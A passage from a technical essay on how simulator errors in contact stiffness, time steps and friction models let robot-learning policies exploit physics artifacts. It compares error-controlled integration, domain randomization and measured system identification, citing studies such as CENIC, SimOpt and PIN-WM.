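Many engines let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, like a spring. If the stiffness of this spring is k, a body of mass m rests at a depth of mg/k in the floor. In the simplest case, without damping, one step of the usual update rule is

v′ = v − (k/m)·x·Δt
x′ = x + v′·Δt

where x is the displacement from the resting position. This motion stays bounded only if

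Δt < 2·√(m/k)

Beyond that limit, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the body gains energy from nowhere. For a 1-kilogram box, the numbers are:

| Contact stiffness | Resting depth in the floor | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 9.8 mm | 63 ms |
| 100,000 N/m | 0.1 mm | 6.3 ms |
| 10,000,000 N/m (roughly steel) | 0.001 mm | 0.6 ms |

This is why engineers have to change stiffness and time step together. If they only shrink the step, the box still sinks 9.8 millimetres into the floor, because a smaller step just solves the equations for a soft floor more accurately. If they only raise the stiffness from the first value to the second, a simulation with a 10-millisecond step becomes unstable, which gives a policy a new artifact to exploit. Multiplying the stiffness by a hundred requires a step ten times smaller. Many engines compute contact forces implicitly,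 meaning from the velocity at the end of the step, which prevents much of this instability but doesn't make a long step accurate.

MuJoCo sets contact stiffness indirectly through `solref`, which holds a time constant and a damping ratio. Paulus and colleagues explain that the solver aims for the motion of a damped spring whose stiffness grows with the inverse square of the time constant. Halving the time constant makes the contact four times stiffer. If the contact followed that spring exactly, with critical damping, the update would become unstable once the step exceeded about 0.83 time constants. At a 2-millisecond step, the time constant would have to stay above 2.4 milliseconds.

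A second group of numbers, `solimp`, sets the impedance d, a value between 0 and 1 that says how strongly a contact can resist being violated. It determines the regularization R, a penalty on using contact force:

R = Â·(1 − d)/d

Here Â is an estimate of how easily the bodies accelerate when the contact pushes on them. An impedance of 0.9 makes R about 11% of Â, and 0.99 makes it about 1%. As R approaches zero, the contact becomes rigid. Regularization makes the solver's problem easier to solve, but it also lets bodies sink and slip.

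Default values can matter a great deal. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot onto the ground, using a 1-millisecond step and default parameters. The robot sank as much as 3.1 centimetres into the ground in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 millimetres in their own engine, also with a fixed 1-millisecond step. The engines took a similar number of solver iterations, 7,613 for MuJoCo and 9,056 for theirs.

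Regularized friction causes a slower artifact, creep. In one common form, the friction force on a body sliding at speed v is

μ·N·v / √(v² + v_s²)

where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the normal force and v_s is a small speed that the engineer chooses. At v = 0 the formula gives no friction at all, so an object in a gripper has to slide a little before friction can hold it up. If the gripper squeezes twice as hard as necessary, the object slides at 0.58·v_s. With v_s at 1 centimetre per second, which is the default in the biomechanics simulator Simbody, the object slips 5.8 centimetres in 10 seconds. With the 0.1 millimetres per second that Kurtz and Castro use, it slips 0.6 millimetres. A smaller time step does not reduce the slip in either case.

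Kurtz and Castro treat contact stiffness and v_s as modelling choices that an engineer must measure or select, like mass. On this view, tightening them changes the equations rather than reducing numerical error. This matters for preventing exploitation because the time step should be as long as accuracy allows, while the stiffness should match that of the real object. A rubber foot, for example, should not be as stiff as steel.

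### Settings that can make things worse

A smaller step can make some artifacts more violent. Zhou and colleagues saw a can fly out of a basket because PhysX removed a false overlap within a single time step. Halving the step would about double the speed needed to remove the same overlap. The threshold that produced the false overlap needed correcting.

Solver settings can't correct errors in collision detection. Beker and colleagues describe Erleben's comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contact information in every test. If the contacts are in the wrong places, the solver still computes precise forces for them.

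Some stabilizing options have side effects. PhysX's extra `enable_stabilization` pass was on by default in the earlier version of Isaac Lab. The *Solver Comparison* notes that it corrupts the force magnitudes reported by contact sensors. This makes it a poor choice for a policy that uses those sensors, since the policy will learn from false readings.

### Letting the engine choose the step

A fixed step has to be small enough for the hardest moment of a simulation, and an engineer can only guess when that will be. Training makes the guess less reliable because it drives the policy into motions nobody tested. Error-controlled integration estimates the error during every step and adjusts the step size accordingly, even in states the engineer did not anticipate.

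For each step, the engine does the following:

1. It computes the next state twice, using two methods of different accuracy.
2. It takes the difference between the two results as an estimate of the error, e.
3. If e is below the tolerance ε, it accepts the step. Otherwise it throws the result away and tries again with a shorter step.
4. In either case, it uses e to choose the length of the next attempt.

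The rule for the length comes from how the error scales. For a step δt, the error is roughly c·δtᵖ, where c is an unknown constant and p depends on the methods (it has nothing to do with the fraction of worlds where a trick works). The ideal step would have an error of exactly ε, so ε = c·δt_newᵖ. Dividing one equation by the other removes c:

δt_new = δt·(ε/e)^(1/p)

If the estimated error is 0.008, the tolerance is 0.001 and p is 3, the ratio ε/e is 1/8. Its cube root is 1/2, so the engine tries again with half the step. With an estimated error of 0.0001, the engine would have accepted the step and made the next one about 2.2 times as long. Practical versions add a safety margin. Kurtz and Castro multiply the result by 0.9, so the failed step would shrink to 45% of its length, with an expected error of about 0.0007.

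Step doubling is a simple way to estimate the error by comparing one full step with two half steps. For a cup in free fall, one full step of the usual update adds g·δt² to the distance the cup would travel at its starting speed. Two half steps add ¾·g·δt², and the exact answer is ½·g·δt². The two estimates differ by ¼·g·δt², which in this case is exactly the error in the better one. With a tolerance of 1 millimetre, the engine could use steps of up to 20 milliseconds while the cup falls, and would shorten them when the cup hits the floor.

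The estimate misses a collision when a full step and two half steps all jump over the same thin wire, because their results agree and the engine accepts the step. Kurtz and Castro acknowledge that thin objects can still pass through each other with their method, and they recommend an accuracy slightly smaller than the smallest feature that matters in the scene.

Paulus and colleagues added error control to MJX to compute correct gradients, which measure how a simulated outcome changes when an input changes slightly. They called the result DiffMJX. To test it, they threw simple shapes onto a surface and recorded how far each one travelled. With MJX's default 2-millisecond step and stiff contacts, the distance oscillated rapidly as they varied the initial velocity. DiffMJX removed the oscillations, although some shapes also needed smoother collision detection before their gradients were correct.

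Those oscillations suggest how an optimizer could exploit a fixed step. A policy that learns to throw at the velocity where the error adds distance would score higher for no physical reason. In a test with a bouncing cube, adaptive steps reduced the error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. The engine also chooses step sizes separately for each simulation on a GPU, so a collision in one does not slow down the others.

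### CENIC

Engineering software for cars and aircraft has used error control for decades, but robotics has mostly avoided it. Robot simulations need very stiff contacts and friction that holds objects almost perfectly still, so conventional methods must take extremely small steps. Kurtz and Castro designed CENIC to avoid this problem.

CENIC calculates the velocities at the end of each step by minimizing a convex function, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The solver is guaranteed to reach that point however long the step is. Conventional implicit methods sometimes fail to find a solution, and the simulator must then discard the step and try a shorter one. CENIC shortens a step only when accuracy requires it. It uses step doubling, which requires three minimizations per step but only two computations of the contact geometry.

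Kurtz and Castro also measure error only in positions, so a velocity error matters once it puts something in the wrong place. When a ball hits a table, its velocity reverses almost instantly, so two simulations that place the impact a millisecond apart differ greatly in velocity but very little in position. Leaving velocity out of the error measure made CENIC over ten times faster in scenes with many contacts.

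They compared CENIC with four other error-controlled methods in five scenes:

- a cylinder falling onto a table
- a gripper holding a peg while the gripper slides down and hits the ground
- a robot arm moving a cracker box
- 20 soft spheres falling into a bin
- 20 stiff spheres and cubes falling into a bin

Only CENIC simulated the last scene faster than real time. In the gripper scene, a conventional method called RK3 produced noisy contact forces while the peg's position still looked right, and the simulated gripper later dropped the peg. A video would not have revealed the problem until the peg fell.

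Another test modelled a suction gripper, whose pull on a light box rises steeply as the box gets closer. With a fixed 10-millisecond step, the force dragged the box into the gripper. CENIC avoided this by adjusting the step size and including the gripper's force when calculating the end-of-step velocities.

In the most realistic test, a person remotely controlled two physical robot arms that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. Kurtz and Castro replayed the recorded arm movements in simulation, with fixed steps and with error control. The speeds below are relative to real time, so 200% means twice as fast as real time.

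| Method | Setting | Speed | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed step | 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step | 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step | 1 ms | 21% | No |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻¹ | 218% | Yes |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻² | 463% | Yes |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻³ | 342% | No |
| Error control | accuracy 10⁻⁴ | 132% | No |

The artifacts were mainly objects rattling or passing through the bin or the rack. The fastest error-controlled run without visible artifacts was about 16 times faster than the fixed-step run without them, and faster than every fixed-step run that had them. CENIC took long steps for most of the task and slowed down when the objects tumbled onto the rack.

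Error control was sometimes slower than a fixed step. In the bin of stiff spheres and cubes, simulating 10 seconds took 0.61 seconds with error control and 0.27 seconds with a fixed 10-millisecond step. Kurtz and Castro also compared CENIC with MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake, which all use fixed steps, by dropping three large rabbit-shaped meshes and the Spot model. CENIC ran at comparable speeds, but the test measured only speed and used one scene at a time. Because GPU engines are built to run thousands of scenes in parallel and CENIC ran on a single CPU thread, the comparison provides little evidence about the computing time a training run would need.

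The dish-rack result is good evidence that error control removes artifacts with little compute in a difficult scene. However, Kurtz and Castro judged the artifacts by eye and used their own engine for both halves of the table. The simulated objects also didn't land exactly where the real ones did, which is unsurprising because small differences grow quickly in such a chaotic scene. More importantly, the arms replayed a recording, so the test involved no policy that could learn to exploit errors. Kurtz and Castro leave policy learning and systematic tests of sim-to-real transfer to future work. Measuring how much exploitation error control prevents would require training policies in CENIC or rerunning existing ones at a finer step.

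### Bodies that hover when they slide

The main objection to relying on stricter settings is that some artifacts remain however small the step is. One is the lift-off that Beker and colleagues describe, which Kurtz and Castro call gliding or hydroplaning.

The exact contact rule says that two touching surfaces must not move into each other. The easier, convex version of the friction problem that many engines solve replaces this with a rule that also involves sliding. In a simplified form, for a body that is a distance h above the floor, rising at speed u and sliding at speed v, the rule is

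h/Δt + u ≥ μ·v

A body that slides at a constant height has u = 0, so h must be at least μ·v·Δt. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a sliding speed of 1 metre per second and a step of 2 milliseconds, the body hovers 1 millimetre above the floor while friction still acts on it. This gap shrinks as the step gets smaller.

Engines with springy contacts, such as MuJoCo and the SAP solver in Drake, also need damping to absorb the energy of an impact. According to Kurtz and Castro, the hovering distance in these engines is also proportional to the damping and therefore does not vanish as the step shrinks. In the simplified model, the gap becomes roughly

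h ≈ μ·v·(Δt + τ)

where τ is a time that describes the strength of the damping. If τ is 20 milliseconds, the same body hovers 11 millimetres above the floor at a 2-millisecond step, and still 10 millimetres at a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Spending twenty times as many steps removes less than a tenth of the gap.

A training algorithm could plausibly exploit this artifact. A simulated foot rides higher the faster it slides, so a walking policy might learn to shuffle over small ridges that would trip a real robot. Kurtz and Castro cite an earlier comparison in which the artifact was judged unacceptable for simulating four-legged robots. Users can reduce the gap by lowering the damping, but then impacts no longer behave like those of the real material. For this reason, Kurtz and Castro say, users often end up with a model further from reality.

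CENIC answers the objection with a different way of making friction convex, taken from Castro's earlier theory of irrotational contact fields. Within each step, the solver calculates friction from the normal force at the start of the step instead of the normal force it is still solving for. Sliding and lifting then no longer depend on each other, and the hovering disappears. The slightly old normal force introduces a new error, but unlike the hovering, this error shrinks with the step, so error control can keep it within the requested accuracy.

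The same approach lets CENIC use separate coefficients for static friction, which holds a resting object in place, and dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding one. Convex fixed-step engines support only one coefficient. Kurtz and Castro simulated a 1-kilogram block on an oscillating conveyor belt with a static coefficient of 1.0 and a dynamic coefficient of 0.5. At an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ the block alternated between sticking and sliding, but they needed 10⁻⁸ to capture the sudden force when it stuck to the belt again. Simulating this effect correctly therefore requires both the better contact model and a strict accuracy setting.

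## The case for measuring first and randomizing little

Physics randomization and stricter solver settings can both be applied without measuring the real robot. If a floor's friction coefficient is 0.8 and the simulator uses 0.4, randomization trains on many values besides the right one, and a smaller time step simulates the wrong friction more accurately. Supporters of measuring first think engineers should find the few errors that matter for their robot and task, correct those from measurements, and randomize only what remains uncertain.

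Measurement can also remove an exploit without making the task harder. In the earlier example, a foot-sliding trick worked only when friction was between 0.4 and 0.6. Randomizing friction from 0.2 to 1.0 defeated the trick, but the policy then had to learn to walk on floors it would never meet. An engineer who measures the floor's friction at 0.8 and randomizes it by 10% either way trains the policy only on friction between 0.72 and 0.88, a realistic range where the trick doesn't work.

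### A walking robot trained without randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) tested how much randomization a four-legged robot needs, using Unitree's Laikago. Peng and colleagues had found that their policies for the same type of robot, although trained with randomization, needed further adaptation on the robot before they could walk.

Xie and colleagues trained in Isaac Gym, Nvidia's GPU simulator, with 1,600 simulated robots in parallel and the same physical parameters in every episode. Each policy followed a rough sketch of a gait, and the network's output corrected the sketched joint angles. A simple controller then turned the corrected angles into motor torques:

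torque = k_p·(target angle − actual angle) − k_d·(joint speed)

The gain k_p sets how stiffly a joint pulls towards its target, and k_d damps the motion. In this work, k_p was 40 newton-metres per radian. The reward measured how closely the robot followed the sketch. Training each policy took 6 to 8 hours on one graphics card.

The policies worked on the physical robot without further training. To find out how much error the policies could tolerate, the researchers made one condition at a time worse until the robot fell within 10 seconds. They added weight (a box of bricks on the real robot), weakened the joint gain, delayed the commands, pushed the simulated robot sideways for 5 seconds and tilted the ground. The gaits included trotting, which moves diagonal pairs of legs together, and pacing, which moves both legs on one side together. The researchers tested three policies per gait in simulation,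 but only one on hardware, to limit the risk of damage.

| Worst condition survived | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass (kg) | 9 ± 3 | 10 | 20 ± 3 | 8 |
| Lowest joint gain (Nm/rad) | 27 ± 2 | 27 | 23 ± 1 | 30 |
| Command delay (ms) | 17 ± 1 | 16 | 17 ± 1 | 16 |
| Sideways push (N) | 50 ± 7 | not measured | 43 ± 2 | not measured |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 11 ± 1 | 4 | 13 ± 1 | 4 |
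| Downhill slope (degrees) | 6 ± 0 | 6 | 11 ± 0 | 6 |

These tolerances are much larger than the errors the researchers expected. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the robot's delay is typically below 4 milliseconds. Training on a wider range of masses and delays would have prepared the policies for errors they could already handle. Muratore and colleagues' unrandomized ball-balancing policies, by contrast, probably could not tolerate the error in viscous friction.

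The simulation sometimes greatly overestimated what the robot could tolerate. When pacing, the real robot carried less than half as much extra weight as the simulated one, and it climbed only much gentler slopes. Engineers who rely on such tests should therefore want a simulated tolerance several times larger than the error they expect.

As in Jakobi's maze, the reward was capped, which left little room for exploitation. The robot could earn at most 1 per time step, by matching the reference motion exactly.

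### Two design choices that randomization did not rescue

Xie and colleagues tested two differences between the projects that might explain why Peng and colleagues' policies had not transferred directly. Xie's policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, which a filter calculated from the robot's sensors, while Peng's received raw readings such as body orientation and joint angles. Peng's project also used a joint gain of 220, while Xie's used 40.

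They trained pacing policies without the body velocity, and trotting policies with a gain of 160 because a gain of 220 could make their robot unstable. They trained each version with and without randomization. The randomization varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, joint gain by 20 newton-metres per radian and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | On the robot |
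|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard | 20 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | works |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 ± 0 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | fails |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | fails |
| Trot, standard | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | works |
| Trot, gain 160 | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | fails |
| Trot, gain 160, randomized | 8 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | fails |

The middle columns show simulation results. Randomization clearly improved only the tolerance for delay, which the robot did not need. The pacing policies became worse at carrying extra mass, even though mass was among the randomized parameters.

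Without velocity readings, the robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell. Training with sideways pushes did not help, because the robot still could not sense the drift well enough to correct it.

The stiff trotting policies were sensitive to when each foot landed. If a joint is 0.1 radians from its target because the foot has not yet reached the ground, a gain of 40 produces a torque of 4 newton-metres, and a gain of 160 produces 16. The real robot sometimes kicked its feet backward when they were supposed to be on the ground. Xie and colleagues suggest that a soft joint behaves more like a force controller than a position controller, which makes an early or late contact less disruptive.

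The useful response to these failures was to find out why the robot fell. Widening the randomization ranges would have been wasted effort.

### Randomizing only the delay

When Xie and colleagues trained the standard trotting policy with randomization, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. They also trained a policy by randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds. It tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot, while the policies trained without randomization tolerated 17 in simulation.

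An engineer can first measure in simulation how large an error in each parameter the policy tolerates, then estimate the likely error on the real robot, and randomize a parameter only if the likely error approaches the tolerable one. The Laikago's delay of under 4 milliseconds needs no randomization. On a robot with a delay of 25 milliseconds, the standard policy would probably fall, while the policy trained with randomized delay would probably stay up.

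Xie and colleagues claim only that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in their setting. They point out that another four-legged robot, the Ghost Minitaur, needed randomized delay, and that ANYmal needed a better model of its motors. They also expect a larger gap between simulation and reality for running and jumping. They chose the joint gains by trial and error, which is a kind of measurement.

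The study did not report tests of terrain friction because, in the researchers' experience, it had not been a significant problem for transfer. This omission is important for simulator exploitation because contact solvers produce artifacts such as hovering and creep when feet slide. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether policies trained this way would exploit those artifacts.

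### Fitting the distribution to the robot

Xie and colleagues chose between fixing a parameter and randomizing it. Engineers can also use measurements to set the centre and width of the randomization range. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for this, SimOpt, in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*. They tested it on two robot arms, one that swung a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole and one that opened a cabinet drawer.

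SimOpt represents the engineer's uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's parameters, with a mean for each parameter and a covariance matrix that records how they vary together. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on simulated worlds drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy three times on the real robot, recording the joint angles and the position of the peg or drawer handle.
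3. Draw 9,600 sets of parameters, run the same policy in each of those worlds, and calculate how far each simulated recording is from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters whose recordings match best, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times with the same real recordings.
5. Retrain the policy on the new distribution and return to step 2.

Each shift solves

minimize E_ξ∼p_new [ D(ξ) ] subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

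where D(ξ) is the mismatch between the simulated and real recordings, and KL measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The limit ε matters because the policy has only trained on the old distribution. In a very different world it might behave erratically, and the comparison would then reveal little about the parameters.

In the peg task, the robot missed the hole at first. After one round it came close, and after two rounds, which required six recorded runs, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The method needed to track only the joint angles and the peg's position, not the rope's bending. In the drawer task, the first policy pushed on the handle from below until the gripper's fingers opened. After one round, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

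Chebotar and colleagues also compared SimOpt with wide randomization, but only in simulation. When they varied the cabinet's sideways position with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer, but at 10 centimetres it only reached the handle. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and shifted it to match a cabinet 15 centimetres away in three rounds and one 22 centimetres away in five. This is evidence for moving a narrow range instead of widening it, although a cabinet's position is much easier to measure than friction or damping. On the real robots, they compared SimOpt only with its own starting distribution.

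SimOpt has an advantage over calibration with motions that an engineer picks because it records the policy under training, including whatever odd motions the optimizer has found. If the policy relies on a simulator error, the real robot will move differently in step 2, and the mismatch will show after three runs.

### Identifying an object from one push

*PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured first and then added a small, fixed amount of randomization. The robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target position and flip a mug from its side to upside down. Both tasks depend heavily on how the object slides.

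A camera on the robot first films the object from many angles, and the program builds a model of its appearance. The robot then pushes the object in a straight line while a second camera records the motion. The program simulates the same push with a guess for the object's mass, inertia, friction and bounciness, which together form θ, and renders the images the camera should have seen. It adjusts θ to minimize

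Σ ‖ rendered image − real image ‖²

over the frames of the video. The program can calculate gradients through both the simulation and the rendering, which indicate which way to adjust each parameter. Li and colleagues then drew each parameter uniformly from within 10% of its identified value and trained a policy across those worlds in the Bullet engine.

They first used a simulator as a stand-in for reality, with 100 test episodes per policy, and then ran 20 trials per task on a real robot. The success rates were:

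| Training worlds | Push, simulated | Flip, simulated | Push, robot | Flip, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world with arbitrary parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization | 33% | 32% | 10% | 25% |
| Identified values only | 92% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Identified values ± 10% | 97% | 83% | 75% | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from identification. On the robot, the policies trained on identified values alone pushed the block to its target in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 with wide randomization. Adding the 10% variation produced two more successes in pushing and one more in flipping, which could easily be chance. The simulated flipping results are better evidence that a little variation helps.

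Li and colleagues also narrowed the wide range around the true values, which an engineer could not do in practice. Simulated success rates rose to 56% for pushing and 43% for flipping at half the width, and to 78% and 61% at a quarter of the width. Training on the true values gave 98% and 89%. The results from one recorded push were therefore close to those from perfect knowledge of the parameters.

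However, Li and colleagues chose the wide range themselves, and they gave the simulated target low friction to make identification more important. Because the target was simulated, it also contained none of the physics that simulators leave out. Success fell by about 20 percentage points on the real robot, and by more on slippery glass, where the robot pushed the T-shaped block to its goal in 45% of trials.

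### Robot time, wear and distorted parameters

One argument against measuring first is the effort and risk of running real robots. Three runs per round are easy for a robot arm in a laboratory, but someone has to reset the scene, and a fall can damage a walking robot. *Physical AI* notes that calibration also competes with other uses of scarce real data. An engineer who fits a simulator to a set of recordings cannot use the same recordings as an independent check of the fit.

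The measurements also apply to only one device. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes system identification as estimating the parameters of a specific robot and its environment. A second robot from the same factory may have different joint friction, and the first robot's motors will change as they warm up and wear out. Randomization at least prepares a policy for such differences if the ranges include them.

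Different parameter values can also produce the same motion. In SimOpt's peg task, more damping could offset joints that gave way too easily. SimOpt's covariance matrix can represent this relationship, so the method can sample pairs of values that fit the recordings, but it cannot determine which pair is correct. Li and colleagues call identification inherently ill-posed for the same reason. When they estimated one parameter at a time and set the others to their true values, their method estimated a friction of 0.03 as 0.0305, but the mass of a 1-kilogram block as 0.76 kilograms. Another method estimated the mass as 19.25 kilograms.

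The mass error probably mattered little in the pushing task. Friction with the floor and resistance to acceleration both grow in proportion to mass, so light and heavy blocks move almost identically when a strong robot pushes them at the same speed. This also makes the mass hard to estimate from a push. But the error would matter if an engineer reused the simulator to train a policy that lifts the block, and the 10% range around 0.76 kilograms would not include the true value.

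Engineers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing better motions. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design* proposes exploratory movements that separate the effects of different parameters. *Physical AI* recommends making fast reversals to measure the motors' response, controlled pushes to measure friction, and lifts of loads to measure inertia.

Better motions do not help if the simulator lacks the relevant physics, because fitting may hide the missing physics in the value of another parameter. Suppose a real drawer resists with a constant 5 newtons plus 20 newtons for every metre per second of speed, but the simulated one has only constant friction. An engineer who pulls the real drawer at 0.1 metres per second measures 7 newtons and sets the simulated friction to 7. The simulation now matches the recording. At 0.5 metres per second, the real drawer resists with 15 newtons, so a policy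 trained in simulation will pull with about half the necessary force. Randomizing the friction by 10% around 7 newtons won't help, because the range ends at 7.7.

A second measurement at a different speed would have exposed the error, since no single friction value fits both speeds. *Physical AI* recommends testing at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data, because this separates parameter errors from model errors, which calibration can't correct.

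Numerical errors can distort parameters too. If an engineer raises the friction coefficient to stop an object from creeping out of a simulated gripper, the coefficient will end up far too high. When the gripper squeezes twice as hard as necessary, doubling the coefficient more than halves the creep, but it also doubles the weight the gripper can hold. Engineers should therefore tighten the solver settings before they identify parameters.

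Narrow randomization ranges also offer less protection against errors in the physics engine. Suppose a floor's real friction is 0.5, and a solver error gives sliding feet an extra push whenever friction is between 0.4 and 0.6. If friction is measured accurately and randomized by 10%, training uses values from 0.45 to 0.55, and the exploit works in every simulated world. A wider range could have made the exploit unreliable by happening to include values where it fails.

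Some researchers doubt that identification is enough even when it goes well. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that models of single components, such as a motor, often fail to predict how the whole robot responds to a disturbance, and that fixed randomization ranges do not cover large changes in the robot's dynamics. It proposes collecting a limited batch of real trajectories, learning a model of the whole system from them and continuing to train the policy in that model. This replaces the engine's errors with the learned model's errors, which an optimizer can also exploit.

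### How practitioners order the steps

Advice published in 2026 mostly agrees on measuring before randomizing. *Physical AI* recommends finding where simulation and reality disagree, correcting the simulator from measurements, training the policy to tolerate the remaining error, and testing the result on the physical system. For tasks that require precision or high performance, Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, similarly recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty with plausible ranges and dependencies between parameters. He warns that very wide ranges can make a policy cautious even on the robot it was designed for.

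Recent projects follow this pattern to varying degrees. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes driving every joint of a robot hand with sinusoidal commands, replaying the same commands in simulation, and fitting each joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated response matches the real one. Training then varies those values, along with link masses and joint friction, around their nominal settings. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose developers trained a small neural network on recorded joint data to predict the torque the motors deliver. They varied quantities such as foot friction and body mass by 5 to 20%, and report significant difficulty with transfer before they added the motor model.

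A known hardware weakness can also guide the choice of what to randomize. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomizes joint friction for the humanoid robot Atlas R1 because the robot's ankle mechanism has high stiction, meaning that it resists starting to move.

The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) credits measured motor models with enabling learned walking policies to transfer directly to hardware. It says randomization makes policies resilient but lowers their performance, because the policy learns an average solution that does not suit any particular robot. The review sees a remedy in policies that estimate the system's parameters while they run, so some of the measuring happens after deployment.

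*Physical AI* illustrates the full sequence with a hypothetical fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers. At one site the robots stall, although the simulated drawer opens easily. Engineers pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacks. They add both to the simulator and fit their values. They then randomize only the damping and the catch force around those values, while varying the handle position and pull direction in new scenes. Finally, they test the retrained policy on drawers not used in the fitting, at that site and elsewhere.

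## Can randomization reach errors that every simulated world shares?

Randomization defeats a trick that works in some simulated worlds and fails in others. Its effect on an error present in every world the program can draw is much less clear, and this is the first point on which the three views differ.

Suppose a simulated foot with a mass of 1 kilogram lands on a floor that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and no damping. On an exact simulation of this floor, the foot would leave the ground as fast as it arrived. But this engine uses the explicit Euler method with a 1-millisecond step, which calculates the new position and the new velocity entirely from the old values:

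x′ = x + v·Δt
v′ = v − ω²·x·Δt

Here ω = √(k/m) is the angular frequency at which the foot would oscillate on the spring, 100 radians per second in this case. In a hard landing gravity is small beside the contact force, so ignore it. The foot's energy is then ½mv² + ½kx². Putting the new values into that formula gives

new energy = old energy × (1 + (ω·Δt)²)

Since ω·Δt is 0.1, the foot gains 1% more energy in every step. Contact lasts half an oscillation, π/ω, which is about 31 steps, so the foot leaves the ground with about 37% more energy than it had on landing (1.01³¹ ≈ 1.37). A foot dropped from 10 centimetres rises to almost 14 centimetres after one bounce and nearly 48 after five. A hopping policy could collect a lot of reward this way.

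| What the designer does | Energy gained per bounce |
|---|---|
| Keeps the original settings | 37% |
| Draws the stiffness from half to double | 25 to 55% |
| Draws the time step from 0.5 to 1.5 ms | 17 to 59% |
| Fixes the time step at 0.1 ms | 3% |

Randomizing the stiffness or the time step changes the size of the gain but never its sign. If the program draws the stiffness evenly from its range, the average gain is about 41%, slightly more than without randomization. The trick works in every world, so p in the survival condition is 1 whatever the range. The smaller step removes most of the gain in every world but requires ten times as many steps.

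Most engines use more stable integrators than this one, so the example shows a principle and not the typical size of their errors. Updating the foot's position with its new velocity instead of its old one keeps the energy bounded, as long as the step is below the stability limit. But sliding bodies do hover in widely used engines, and that error has the same structure, because the gap is positive for every positive value of friction, speed and step.

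### When a parameter can imitate the error

The outcome changes if the designer also randomizes the floor's damping. Explicit Euler affects the foot roughly as a negative damping of k·Δt would, which is 10 newton-seconds per metre here. If the program draws the damping from 0 to 30, the foot moves as if the range were −10 to 20. It gains energy only when the draw is below 10, which happens in a third of the worlds, so the trick becomes unreliable. The numerical error is still there, but randomizing the damping can offset it because damping happens to have an effect of the same form.

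Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, turned this idea into a general argument. They split every randomized quantity into its nominal value and a deviation, and moved all the deviations to one side of the equation of motion. In the notation used above for one engine update, with bars for nominal values, the result is

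M̄·a + b̄ = u + J̄ᵀf̄ + τ(s, ξ)

where s is the state of the robot and ξ the drawn parameters. A leg that is 10% too heavy moves like the nominal leg with an extra torque that resists acceleration. Randomization is therefore equivalent to adding torques τ, and the engine's formulas fix the forms those torques can take. Wider ranges make them larger but do not add new forms.

Cha and colleagues name two limits on these forms. Many simulators don't let the designer change every relevant parameter, such as contact softness, during training. The formulas may also be too simple, as when a motor model leaves out how friction changes with speed or how a gearbox responds differently in each direction. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of whole engines, since varying the parameters doesn't change the contact solver or the integrator.

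Lee writes that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training. Results therefore depend heavily on which parameters the designer picks, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out. Cha and colleagues say that successful transfer requires the real robot's deviation to be one of the torques that randomization can produce. That is too strict, because Xie and colleagues' Laikago robot walked without any randomization and tolerated errors several times larger than expected.

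Others expect randomization to be most useful where the model is wrong. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) reports results that favour measuring first, but its "reality" was a simulator with the same equations as the model being fitted. It says the dominant errors in real transfer are unmodelled friction, backlash, latency and contact, which fitting masses and lengths cannot remove. It predicts that broad randomization would be worthwhile against these errors, but does not test this. The reasoning is that a policy able to cope with many kinds of variation may also cope with an effect it has never met. Experiments on two walking robots give some idea of how well this works.

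### Friction that the simulator left out

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram six-legged robot from Lenovo. They first used the usual randomization of joint inertia, damping, motor strength and control gains. With that policy, the real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward.

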